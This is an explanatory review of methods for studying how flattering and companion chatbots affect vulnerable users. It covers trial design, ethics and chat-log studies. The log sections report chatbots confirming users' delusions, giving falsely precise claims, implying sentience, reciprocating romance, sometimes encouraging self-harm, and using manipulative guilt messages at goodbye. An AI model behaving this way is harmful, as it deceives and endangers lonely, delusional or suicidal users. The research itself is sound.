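In *enriched sampling*, researchers recruit more members of a group than a random sample would contain. If at-risk people are 1% of the population but researchers make them half of a 2,000-person trial, the smallest detectable subgroup difference falls from 1.26 to 0.25. A random sample would need about 50,000 participants for the same precision.

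Researchers would need to reweight the enriched trial's raw average to estimate the chatbot's average effect on the public. Suppose the chatbot makes at-risk people worse by 0.5 and has no effect on others. If half the trial's participants but only 1% of the public are at risk, the raw average is −0.25 and the population average is 0.01 × (−0.5), or −0.005. Reporting the two groups separately is more useful than either average. Researchers also have to choose the right trait for identifying at-risk people, and there is tentative evidence from Guingrich and Graziano's trial that loneliness may be a poor guide to who bonds with a chatbot.

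Finding the participants can be harder than running the trial. OpenAI's classifiers flagged about 0.15% of ChatGPT users as showing signs of severe distress (the match with the harm-button bound is a coincidence). To find 400 people with a condition that common, researchers would have to screen

400 ÷ 0.0015 ≈ 267,000 people

and every eligible person would have to agree to take part. Split into two equal groups, those 400 would allow the trial to detect an average effect of about 0.28. At the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid, a one-minute screening questionnaire would cost about £53,000 in participants' pay. That is affordable for a large project, but few panels could supply so many people.

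Screening errors make this worse. Suppose the questionnaire correctly flags 90% of people with the condition and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Of the 267,000 people screened, it would correctly flag 360 and wrongly flag nearly 2,700. If researchers enrolled everyone flagged, only about one participant in eight would have the condition, and the others would again dilute the results. To prevent this, researchers would have to assess all of the roughly 3,000 flagged people a second time, more carefully. For rare conditions, it is usually easier to recruit patients who have already been diagnosed at clinics, though patients in treatment may react differently from people no clinician has seen.

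### The danger of testing many groups

Researchers who don't know which trait matters, and so test them all, risk false positives. If a chatbot affects everyone equally and the researchers run 20 independent subgroup tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If a headline reported only the one significant result, say that friendly chatbots harm widowers, readers wouldn't know that the other 19 tests found nothing.

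Another common mistake is to conclude that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other. Suppose a trial of 2,000 people finds that a chatbot makes its 200 lonely participants worse by 0.30 and the other 1,800 worse by 0.08. Only the effect on lonely people is significant, but the difference of 0.22 is less than 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, part of a widely used guideline for reporting trials, advises researchers to test the difference itself. It cites a survey in which 35 of 50 trial reports analysed subgroups, but only 42% of those 35 tested whether the effects differed.

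*An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* gives more credence to subgroup findings if researchers recorded the analysis before seeing the data, ideally with a prediction of the effect's direction. Researchers can also require stronger evidence from each test. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 keeps the overall chance of a false positive across 20 tests at or below 5%, but raises the smallest detectable difference for a 10% group from 0.42 to about 0.58. For their multiple outcomes, Kirk and colleagues used a less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones.

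In safety research, a very strict threshold can lead researchers to dismiss a real harm to a small group as noise. They would do better to treat a suspicious subgroup result as a reason for another trial. *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials* recommends that, when several tests of a subgroup effect agree, researchers plan a new trial with enough participants from that subgroup alone. If lonely people seemed to do worse with a friendly chatbot, a trial with 400 lonely volunteers could test the finding far better than one with another 2,000 members of the general public.

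## Can at-risk people be included in trials safely?

Ethics boards may resist a trial that gives 400 lonely volunteers a chatbot, since they are often wary even of asking vulnerable people questions. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a survey in which 65% of ethics committee members were concerned that suicide research might increase participants' risk. Of the 123 trauma researchers Jaffe, Hein and DiLillo surveyed for *How Concerned Are Institutional Review Boards About Trauma-Related Research?*, 60% said a board had raised concerns about asking people about past trauma, and 14% said a board had refused a protocol.

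Research on the effects of such questions is fairly reassuring, and several trials have already given chatbots to depressed or lonely people. Neither the research nor the trials cover weeks of contact with a chatbot built to flatter. But researchers could learn a lot without giving anyone a worse chatbot than the one they already use.

### Does asking about suicide or trauma do harm?

*The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 studies that exposed people to questions or other material about suicide. Suicidal thoughts fell slightly, by 0.13 standard deviations, and the odds of suicidal behaviour were about 29% lower (odds ratio 0.714).

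The fall in suicidal thoughts is weaker evidence of a benefit than it looks. According to The Mental Elf's *Asking about suicide does not cause harm, in fact it may help*, it comes from four samples that researchers questioned before and after a study. People often improve after a bad spell whether or not anyone asks them about it. In seven samples that compared people who saw suicide-related material with people who did not, the material had no effect on suicidal thoughts. The result on suicide attempts does come from comparisons between groups, but there were only four. The evidence for no detectable harm is stronger than the evidence for a benefit. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), a separate meta-analysis of 13 articles, also found no significant harm.

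Questions about trauma upset some people. In *Does it hurt to ask?*, Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues (2015) combined 70 samples totaling 73,959 adults and concluded that taking part can cause some immediate distress, but not extreme distress. People with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) were more distressed than others, particularly in interviews, but they too generally found the experience positive and did not regret it. *Developing Guidelines for Conducting Stigma Research With Transgender and Nonbinary Individuals* cites a meta-analysis in which about 25% of adults reported distressing effects from trauma research, though the figure varied widely between studies (interquartile range 4.3% to 50%).

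Ordinary mental health questionnaires seem to cause very little distress. In *Does Answering Survey Questions About Mental Health Cause Distress?*, Paing, O'Keefe and colleagues asked 337 Prolific members about depression and anxiety and found that the questions raised distress by 0.10 standard deviations compared with neutral ones. In a second experiment, with 871 people, they asked about trauma symptoms. Before collecting data, they had decided to treat any effect smaller than 0.2 as too small to matter, and both effects were significantly smaller than that.

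All these results are averages, so they could hide a badly affected minority. For *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023) sent questions to the phones of 82 people with current suicidal thoughts, four times a day for three weeks. Average mood did not worsen, but afterwards 22% said the study had lowered their mood and 18% said it had affected their suicidal thoughts. People with PTSD or more severe depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts were more likely to report such effects. *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* describes a similar pattern in a group at particularly high risk. Some participants said repeated questions had intensified or even started suicidal thoughts for a few hours, but nobody reported an effect on suicidal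 behaviour.

Kivelä and colleagues took precautions that panel studies usually lack. They wrote a safety plan with each participant, informed the participant's doctor, and telephoned anyone who had not responded for 72 hours. The study therefore shows only that people with suicidal thoughts can take part in intensive research when these precautions are in place. The studies that Blades and colleagues pooled have a similar limit, because ethics committees had approved all of them and most of them probably had safeguards.

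### From a questionnaire to a flattering chatbot

Studies of questionnaires about suicidal thoughts can't show how a flattering chatbot would affect someone at risk, because the chatbot responds to what the person says, while a questionnaire moves on to the next question whatever the answer. If a man writes that his family would be better off without him, the chatbot could treat this as an insight, and do so every night for a month.

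Some evidence suggests that more intense procedures distress more people. *The Burden of Research on Trauma for Respondents* describes a study of 100 women with PTSD who were seeking psychotherapy. The questionnaires distressed 8% of them, compared with 19% for a clinical interview and 53% for talking about the trauma itself, but 95% were willing to do a similar assessment again. Distress during a study is therefore not the same as harm, and many people accept it for a purpose they value. Still, the jump from 8% to 53% is a good reason not to treat questionnaire research as evidence that chatbots are safe.

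Evidence from questionnaires is still useful to a chatbot trial because the researchers have to ask about suicide to monitor their participants. An ethics board therefore has little reason to worry about the monitoring and can concentrate on the risks of the chatbot.

### Trials that gave chatbots to distressed or lonely people

The best-known of these trials tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth. Heinz and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) calls the study the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot, one that composes its own replies. The researchers recruited 210 adults with clinically significant depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list (National Elf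 Service, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*).

Depression scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points among people on the waiting list, on a scale where a fall of five is clinically meaningful. Symptoms of anxiety and eating disorders also improved more with Therabot, by about 0.8 standard deviations. Only seven people dropped out over eight weeks. The comparison somewhat overstates the chatbot's benefit, because people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing.

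Staff read every reply after Therabot sent it. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns and another 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 27,600 in total. If Therabot answered each message once, staff had to correct about one reply in 2,100. That rate is low, but participants had already read the reply by the time anyone corrected it, and a correction that arrives hours later may be too late for someone in a crisis.

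The JMIR trial had stricter controls on the chatbot and a lower-risk sample. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues gave 160 American adults one of two versions of Woebot, a self-help chatbot, for two weeks in 2023. One version used generative AI and the other followed prewritten rules. Participants did not have to be distressed, and the researchers excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year. A classifier screened every message that participants wrote. If it detected signs of danger, the message never reached the language model and the participant was offered a list of helplines.

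The Woebot trial had no serious adverse events. Two reviewers checked each of the 2,207 generated replies and found no breach of the rules against diagnosing, giving medical advice, being offensive or going off topic. But a reply could follow these rules and still be poor. When a participant told Woebot only that they felt hungover, it answered that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". This is a mild case of the indiscriminate validation that critics fear, and it occurred even though clinicians had helped to constrain the product. Woebot's maker paid for the trial and employed the researchers.

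Other recent pilots used similar safeguards. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an automatic safety alert. A clinician reviewed every alert and none was urgent enough for a phone call, but the researchers had excluded higher-risk users. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* reports no serious adverse events among students whose therapists could monitor their chats.

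Reports of "no adverse events" are hard to compare because researchers rarely say what would count as one. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* found that none of the studies it reviewed defined the term. *Breaking Barriers* cites the Therabot trial as having had no adverse events, although staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns. Both statements can be true only if a concern serious enough for staff to contact a participant doesn't count as an adverse event.

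*A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* defines harm as worsening psychotic symptoms, suicidal thoughts with increased risk, or heightened anxiety and agitation. A facilitator sat in on every session, took notes and could alert the patient's psychiatrist. The study was preliminary, but it shows that researchers can enrol people with a psychotic disorder if they run the trial in a clinic. Using a chatbot alone at night on a phone is quite different from a supervised session, so even a perfect safety record would not show that unsupervised use is safe.

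### Severely lonely students with a companion

A trial in China comes closest to testing relationship-seeking on people at risk. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo randomly divided 120 severely lonely college students into two groups. One group followed a plan of regular conversations with Replika, in which they shared their feelings and experiences. The other group had access to counselling and mental health events, and their teachers were encouraged to give them more attention.

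The Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months. Its members also had less social anxiety and more confidence in social situations. If a companion reliably drew lonely people away from others, we would expect at least some of these results to be worse.

Students probably knew which group the researchers hoped would improve, and they rated their own loneliness. A student in the comparison group may also have had access to a counselling room but never entered it. Hedrih mentions no adverse events or safety monitoring, so the trial is better evidence of average benefit than of safety for the worst-affected student. If Replika seriously harmed one in 20 of the about 60 students who used it, that would be three students.

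These trials show that researchers can recruit people who are depressed, anxious or severely lonely, keep them in a study and respond to warning signs. But all the chatbots were meant to help, and no trial randomly assigned people to more or less flattery, so the trials don't measure how much harm flattery does.

### Designs that avoid assigning a worse chatbot

Researchers could test whether flattery harms vulnerable people by reducing it. They would recruit people who already talk to a flattering chatbot for hours, let half continue as before, and move the other half to a less flattering version. If the second group improves relative to the first, the flattery was probably doing harm. No participant would receive more flattery than they had already chosen.

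Some features would be easy to justify removing. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, when users said goodbye. An ethics board could hardly object that users who don't receive these messages are getting the worse treatment.

Researchers can also compare two personalities that informed people consider reasonable. A warm chatbot that disagrees gently and a plainer one that gives the same advice are both defensible for a depressed person, and nobody knows which is better. This uncertainty, which medical researchers call *equipoise*, makes it fair to assign people to one or the other at random. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, made this kind of comparison in a pilot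 that assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. But two reasonable chatbots differ less than a sycophantic and a harsh one, so the trial needs more participants to detect a difference.

When testing a chatbot personality that is new to participants, researchers could start with a mild version and strengthen it in steps, as early drug trials do with doses. Kirk and colleagues' steering vector would suit this well because its strength can be adjusted in small increments. Twenty people might use the mildest version for four weeks, and researchers would enrol 20 more at the next strength only if the first group did well.

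Even if none of 20 people in the first step is seriously harmed, the risk of serious harm could still be as high as about 15%. Raising the dose in steps also relies on higher doses being more dangerous, which was not true for attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A dependency that takes three months to develop would not show up before the next dose began.

### Who watches, and who can stop the trial

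Any of these designs would need someone to respond when a participant gets worse. *Understanding suicidal transitions in Australian adults* describes a workable arrangement for a study of suicidal people. All participants repeatedly receive a list of services and access to a safety-planning tool, and any of them can ask for a call. A clinical psychologist assesses those who meet set criteria, such as a recent suicide attempt.

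Researchers have to decide whether to read conversations as they happen. Kivelä and colleagues did not read answers in real time, and told participants so. This approach is honest and affordable, but it suits a questionnaire better than a chatbot, because the chatbot's next reply may add to the danger. An automatic classifier that alerts a clinician is a reasonable compromise, though it will miss some cases, and participants may hold back if they know about it.

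An independent safety board should decide whether the trial continues. Its members, typically clinicians and a statistician with no stake in the result, would see each group's outcomes during the trial, but the researchers would not. Campellone and colleagues had guidelines for stopping after a serious event caused by the study. When the researchers work for the chatbot's maker, as they did in that study, outsiders should decide whether to stop.

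### Including people who read poorly

The retired builder needs different safeguards. His main difficulty is getting into the study, and the trials above did little to make that easier. In the Woebot trial, only three of 160 participants had not finished high school, and none of them received the generative version. About 60% of the Therabot sample had a degree.

Researchers could read the consent form aloud to the builder, in short sentences, and then ask him to explain in his own words what will happen and how he can leave. Some of the researchers surveyed by Jaffe, Hein and DiLillo had used a quiz to satisfy their board that participants understood the study, but a written quiz would again require him to read. If everyone were offered the spoken version, the builder would not have to say that he reads badly.

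A builder who squints at text on his phone could also talk to the chatbot instead of typing. In *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*, a paper on designing a chatbot for depressed patients in Hong Kong, several participants thought a text-based chatbot would be less suitable for people uncomfortable with typing. But voice also changes the treatment. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people talked for longer when the chatbot had a voice, and a spoken answer can convey certainty through its tone. Both groups in a trial would need the same voice, and the results might not apply to the builder when he uses text.

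Researchers would have to recruit people like him outside the panels. Adult education classes include people who know they struggle with reading and want help. Through clinics, researchers could reach people who have medicines to manage, including some who have never told anyone about their difficulty. Libraries can provide a computer, a quiet room and staff whom visitors already trust, though people who avoid print may avoid libraries too. Researchers should recruit in more than one kind of place and give participants a short reading test.

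Overconfidence is easier to test safely than flattery, because researchers can correct a false belief before anyone acts on it. They could ask the builder to advise an invented patient about invented tablets, with help from a chatbot that sounds either certain or suitably doubtful. The researchers would record whether he follows the chatbot when it is wrong, then go through every error with him before he leaves. Nobody would take a tablet, and the trial would measure whether a confident tone misleads weak readers more than strong ones. It would not show what he does at home with his own prescription, where he has more reason to be careful and might ask a pharmacist.

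### A protocol for lonely people who already have a companion

Suppose researchers want to know whether a less flattering companion chatbot would be better for lonely people who already use these chatbots. The following protocol is illustrative, and a real one would need advice from clinicians and companion users.

The trial enrols 400 adults who score high on a loneliness scale and whose app records show that they have talked to the same companion app for at least an hour a day for three months. Researchers also ask how much they want company, since lonely people don't always want it. People with depression or suicidal thoughts can join after an interview with a clinician. People with a current suicide plan or acute psychosis do not join and get help immediately. Every participant gives a phone number and an emergency contact, writes a safety plan and agrees that the researchers may inform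 a doctor.

Half the trial's participants would keep their companion unchanged. For the other half, the companion would keep its name, voice and memory of past conversations but become less sycophantic over two weeks. It would tell users when it thinks they are mistaken and let them leave without complaint, while staying warm. Participants would know that there are two versions and that theirs may change, but not which one they have. Engineers would have to test beforehand that they can reduce the flattery without reducing the warmth, since Kirk and colleagues' steering vector changed both together. The company that runs the app would also have to cooperate.

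**Outcomes.** The main outcome is loneliness after 12 weeks. Researchers also record depression, time with other people, time with the companion and distress about the change. They ask about distress every week to catch early problems. If a fifth of the 400 participants drop out, the smallest average effect the trial could detect rises from 0.28 standard deviations to about 0.31. Keeping people for much longer would be difficult. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey of Character.AI users, only 439 of 1,182 people answered again about a year later.

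The clinicians would have many alerts to handle. If alerts were as common as in the two trials that reported them, 8% to 20% of participants (32 to 80 people) would trigger at least one. Lonelier participants and a longer trial would probably raise that number.

A participant who develops a suicide plan gets a call from a clinician the same day and can switch back to the old version of the companion. Any suicide attempt pauses recruitment until the safety board has reviewed it, whichever version the person had. The board also counts participants whose depression score rises by at least five points, if a clinician confirms that they are seriously worse. If the new version makes no difference, each of these cases is equally likely to come from either group. The board can therefore set a stopping rule in advance, such as pausing if at least seven of the first ten cases had the new version.

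| True effect of the new version on serious worsening | Chance of a pause at 7 of 10 cases | Chance of a pause at 8 of 10 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 17% | 5% |
| Doubles the risk | 56% | 30% |
| Triples the risk | 78% | 53% |

With the stricter limit of eight, the board would rarely get a false alarm, but it would miss a doubling of the risk 70% of the time. Seven is the better choice, since a needless pause delays the trial by a few weeks and the board can restart it after reviewing the cases. The board should apply the same limit in the other direction. If seven of the first ten cases were among people who kept the old companion, it would have to consider offering everyone the new one.

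### What this protocol would miss

The trial could not estimate the harm of starting to use a companion. For a given user, that harm is

(state if they continue − state if they never started) = (state if they continue − state if they switch) + (state if they switch − state if they never started)

and the trial measures only the first term on the right. Suppose a woman would score 40 on a loneliness scale from 0 to 100 if she had never downloaded the app. She scores 52 if she continues and 47 if she switches. The trial would credit the switch with a five-point improvement, while the companion had cost her 12 points. If she had lost touch with her friends over the past year, a more honest chatbot would not bring them back in 12 weeks.

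The trial would also miss people who have already stopped using the app. Some may have quit because it made them worse, and a few may be in hospital. Among the Character.AI users who answered the second survey, 108 of 439 no longer used chatbots. People who still spend an hour a day with a companion chatbot may be the ones who do well with it.

The other danger is that the change itself hurts participants. Users of the companion app Soulmate compared its closure to a death, and a companion that suddenly starts to disagree may feel like a friend who has turned cold. If the woman's score rose to 55 in the week after her companion changed, a measurement that week would make the flattering version look three points better than the honest one. A gradual change, the option to switch back and a long enough follow-up reduce this problem but can't remove it.

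*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) offers some reassurance about withdrawing access to AI. The researchers asked 306 people to give up AI for 14 days and compared them with 319 who gave it up for one day. Loneliness fell more in the first group (a coefficient of −0.099, p = 0.028), and social interaction increased. But participants used AI for purposes that included work and entertainment, so the average result may reflect people who did not rely on it for companionship, and it is weak evidence about those who do.

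### The case for exclusion

A researcher who gives a suicidal person a harmful chatbot has helped cause any harm that follows, which is morally different from failing to prevent harm that would have happened anyway. The usual safeguards don't fully answer this objection to including at-risk people. A clinician on call helps only if someone raises the alarm, and Therabot's staff saw bad replies after participants did. In Kivelä and colleagues' study, the people with the most severe symptoms were also the most likely to report that even being asked questions had affected them badly. Safety results from mildly ill participants are therefore weak evidence that severely ill ones would be safe.

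At-risk people may also sign a consent form without giving valid consent. A man who regards his companion chatbot as his only friend may agree to anything that seems to protect his access to it. Someone desperate for treatment may mistake a flattering chatbot for therapy, even if the form clearly explains that it is not.

There is also a good argument that the knowledge isn't worth the risk. If companies can stop a chatbot from praising bad decisions or endorsing delusions at little expense, they should do so because the danger is plausible, without waiting for researchers to show how many vulnerable people it injures. On this view, the burden of proof belongs to the manufacturer, and a trial that demonstrates the harm of flattery shifts that burden to patients.

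### The case for inclusion

Removing flattery could itself do harm. The severely lonely students in China apparently benefited from a companion designed to be a friend. A company that made its chatbot colder as a precaution might take comfort away from people who have little else, and it would not learn this from a trial that excluded them. Without evidence from vulnerable users, nobody can be sure which version is safer.

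Excluding vulnerable people also leaves them with products adjusted for the average panel member. Many of them can decide for themselves whether to take part in a trial. A depressed woman who holds a job and raises children does not lose the right to volunteer because she scores high on a questionnaire. The studies of trauma survivors suggest that most people in her position would not regret taking part, and some may value the chance to make use of a bad experience.

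Researchers can ask people about joining a trial even during an acute crisis. For *An Emergency Department Survey on Research Participation*, Skoblenick, Hsu and Swainson (2023) interviewed 50 patients who had come to a hospital with suicidal thoughts or after a suicide attempt, and asked whether they would join a hypothetical drug trial. But the drug was a possible treatment, while a flattering chatbot offers such patients no benefit to offset the risk.

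The case for exclusion is most convincing for people in acute psychosis or with a suicide plan who have never used a flattering chatbot. Assigning them one could do irreversible damage and offers them no prospect of benefit. The case is much weaker for a lonely man who already talks to a companion chatbot every night and would join a trial of a more honest version. The burden-of-proof argument does not count against that trial either, because the researchers would be testing the remedy. People with stable depression and no attachment to any chatbot fall between these two cases. For them, a trial comparing two sensible personalities seems acceptable, but one that deliberately increases flattery does not.

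## What do chat logs show about vulnerable users?

Researchers who study chat logs don't have to give anyone a flattering chatbot, because the conversations have already happened. Logs also include people whom trials exclude, such as users who were delusional or suicidal at the time. The main weakness of logs is that researchers can't tell from them how a person would have fared with a different chatbot.

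A company can analyse logs of millions of its customers' conversations, but it usually knows little about the customers. Users can also donate their chat histories to outside researchers, often with answers to a survey. Researchers then know more about each person, but few people donate, and those who do may be unusual.

### Analysing conversations that nobody reads

To protect users' privacy, companies can have a language model read conversations instead of a person. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this in the companion study to the OpenAI and MIT trial. The model served as a *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories. It received a conversation and a question, such as whether the user seemed lonely or whether the chatbot used a pet name, and answered yes, no or unsure. The researchers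 kept only the answers, linked to an internal identifier for each user.

Accounts of the size of Phang and colleagues' study differ. The copy of the paper on OpenAI's website gives over 4 million conversations in its abstract and over 3 million in its body. The MIT Media Lab mentions nearly 40 million "interactions", which probably refers to the roughly 36 million separate judgements the classifiers made.

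Among people who spoke to ChatGPT aloud, the study compared randomly chosen users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice feature on at least one day. Classifiers detected more emotional content in power users' conversations, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of it. Trials in which participants are asked to chat for a few minutes a day mostly miss this group.

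OpenAI also surveyed both groups and received 4,076 responses. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to expect distress if it changed. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while the voice feature was at first available only on phones, so the survey probably missed many people who talked to the chatbot but never used the website.

Heavy users can look more troubled than they are because their conversations are longer. Suppose a classifier checks each message separately, wrongly flags 1% of them, and marks a conversation as lonely if it flags any message. It would then wrongly mark about 5% of five-message conversations but 87% of those with 200 messages. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias. In their main analysis, the model classified each conversation as a whole, which avoids this particular problem.

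### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best-known figures on vulnerable users, which are estimates for three categories.

| What OpenAI counted | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, under a broader definition that includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
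| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania came to roughly half a million people. The categories overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. OpenAI describes the figures as initial estimates that may change materially as its methods improve.

The share of users who show signs of suicidal planning over a year depends on how often the weekly 0.15% are the same people. In a stable user base, the yearly figure would also be 0.15% if they were always the same people, and 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%, if they were different people each week. The true figure is somewhere in between, and it affects study design. Researchers could recruit a small, permanently distressed group once and follow it, but to detect brief crises among many different people, they would have to check everyone repeatedly.

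### Why most alarms can be false

Like the screening questionnaire described earlier, a classifier looking for a rare condition can flag more people without the condition than with it. Suppose that 0.15% of users are planning suicide, and that a classifier correctly flags 90% of them (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its *specificity*). Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 true cases and 9,985 other people, so only about 12% of flagged users would be true cases. The others might include a novelist working on a suicide scene or a nurse asking about overdoses. Researchers could reassess the people the questionnaire flagged, but they can't check the classifier's flags unless someone reads the logs. A researcher who only counted flags would report that 1.13% of users were suicidal, more than seven times the true share.

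The errors would also make differences between suicidal users and everyone else look smaller. Suppose suicidal users' conversations differed from other people's by 0.8 standard deviations on some measure. If the falsely flagged users were typical of everyone else, the flagged group's average would differ by only about 0.1 standard deviations.

OpenAI says in a footnote that it accepts some false positives to find more real cases. The classifier in this example would flag about 1% of users even if none were suicidal, so OpenAI's figure of 0.15% can't be a raw count from such a classifier. OpenAI's system must make far fewer false alarms, or the company must have corrected for them, but it did not publish the error rates with the estimates. If 0.15% were a raw count, the true share would be about 0.06% for a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, and 0.30% for one that made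 no false alarms but missed half the cases.

### How often Claude confirmed false beliefs

Anthropic's study of its own chatbot, Claude, measured the chatbot's behaviour as well as the users' distress. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values. One language model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Another step grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could see common patterns without reading anyone's messages.

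In Anthropic's sample, about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, which includes confirming a delusion. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, which would be around 5,000 conversations. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people.

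Claude most often risked distorting users' view of reality through sycophantic validation. In one group of conversations, it repeatedly told users who believed they were under surveillance that they were right, using words such as "CONFIRMED". The next most common pattern was false precision, a form of overconfidence in which Claude made specific claims about things nobody could know. Sycophancy and overconfidence therefore both contribute to potentially harmful conversations outside the laboratory, although Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm.

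The more vulnerable a user seemed, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe potential for distortion. This is the closest these company studies come to evidence that vulnerable people get worse conversations, but there are other possible explanations. The same model rated the user's vulnerability and the chatbot's behaviour from the same text, so a dramatic conversation could have raised both ratings. Vulnerable people may also talk more about relationships, and about 8% of conversations on that topic had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software.

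The ratings are approximate. In tests, over 95% were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. The share of severe cases could therefore be quite inaccurate.

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. A company that relied on user ratings to detect this kind of harm would therefore miss it, and might train its chatbot to cause more of it.

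### Nineteen people who reported harm

Outside researchers have to ask for logs. A Stanford-led study, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), collected the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had. Many came through a support group, and journalists referred others. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. One user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies, while the chatbot flattered them. Another died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

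All 19 users whose logs were studied attributed sentience to the chatbot, and in all but one log it claimed or implied that it had feelings or was sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after romantic messages as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in a long conversation may have been more likely to become romantic.

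The researchers checked by hand every message that their classifier flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed that 69 expressed suicidal thoughts and 82 expressed violent ones. After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56% of the time, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm about 10% of the time.

Some of the paper's other figures contradict each other:

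- The chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in 33.3% of cases according to one passage and 17% according to another. The second may be a slip, because the paper also reports that the chatbot *discouraged* violence in 16.7% of cases.
- Sycophancy appears in more than 70% or more than 80% of the chatbot's messages.
- Either 15 or all 19 of the users expressed romantic interest.

Even the lower figure for sycophancy is hard to interpret. The researchers counted a message as sycophantic if it summarized what the user had just said. The chatbot did this in 36% of its messages, but good listeners do it too. The researchers also had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. If sycophancy is equally common in those users' conversations, its frequency here doesn't explain why these 19 people became deluded.

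Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion, which is why every user in their sample showed them. Their study can therefore show that a chatbot sometimes joins in a delusion for months, but not how often this happens. Three people wrote or received more than half of all the messages, so for some results the researchers averaged within each person first to keep these three from dominating.

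The classifier reported nearly twice as many cases as human raters did in a test on 280 randomly chosen messages, each checked for one of the study's 28 behaviours. It flagged 49 messages, but the raters agreed with only 19 of those flags and found six cases that it had missed. Moore and colleagues recommend using it only for broad statistics or to choose messages for people to check.

### Companions and role-play

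Donated logs are more useful when researchers also know something about the donors' lives. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. Of these, 237 also donated their chats, a total of 464,687 messages.

Only 11.8% of the people surveyed named companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot using words such as "friend" or "partner". In the donated chats, users sought emotional or social support in 80% of sessions and took part in romantic or intimate role-play in 68%. A trial that identified companion users with a single question about their main purpose would miss most of the people who treat a chatbot as a companion.

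Role-play makes the logs harder to interpret, because a user who writes "I have nothing left to live for" may be playing a defeated knight. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 conversations donated by users of Character.AI and Replika, and kept 145 after excluding those that were too short or consisted of role-play unrelated to the user's real identity. Such strict filtering reduces false alarms but may remove people who express real distress through a character. One participant in Moore and colleagues' study started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

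Zhang and colleagues found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use the chatbot mainly for companionship, and that people who used it this way had lower well-being. The association with lower well-being was stronger among those who used the chatbot intensively or confided in it a lot. But among users in general, more intensive use went with higher well-being. These results suggest that how people use a chatbot matters more than how much they use it.

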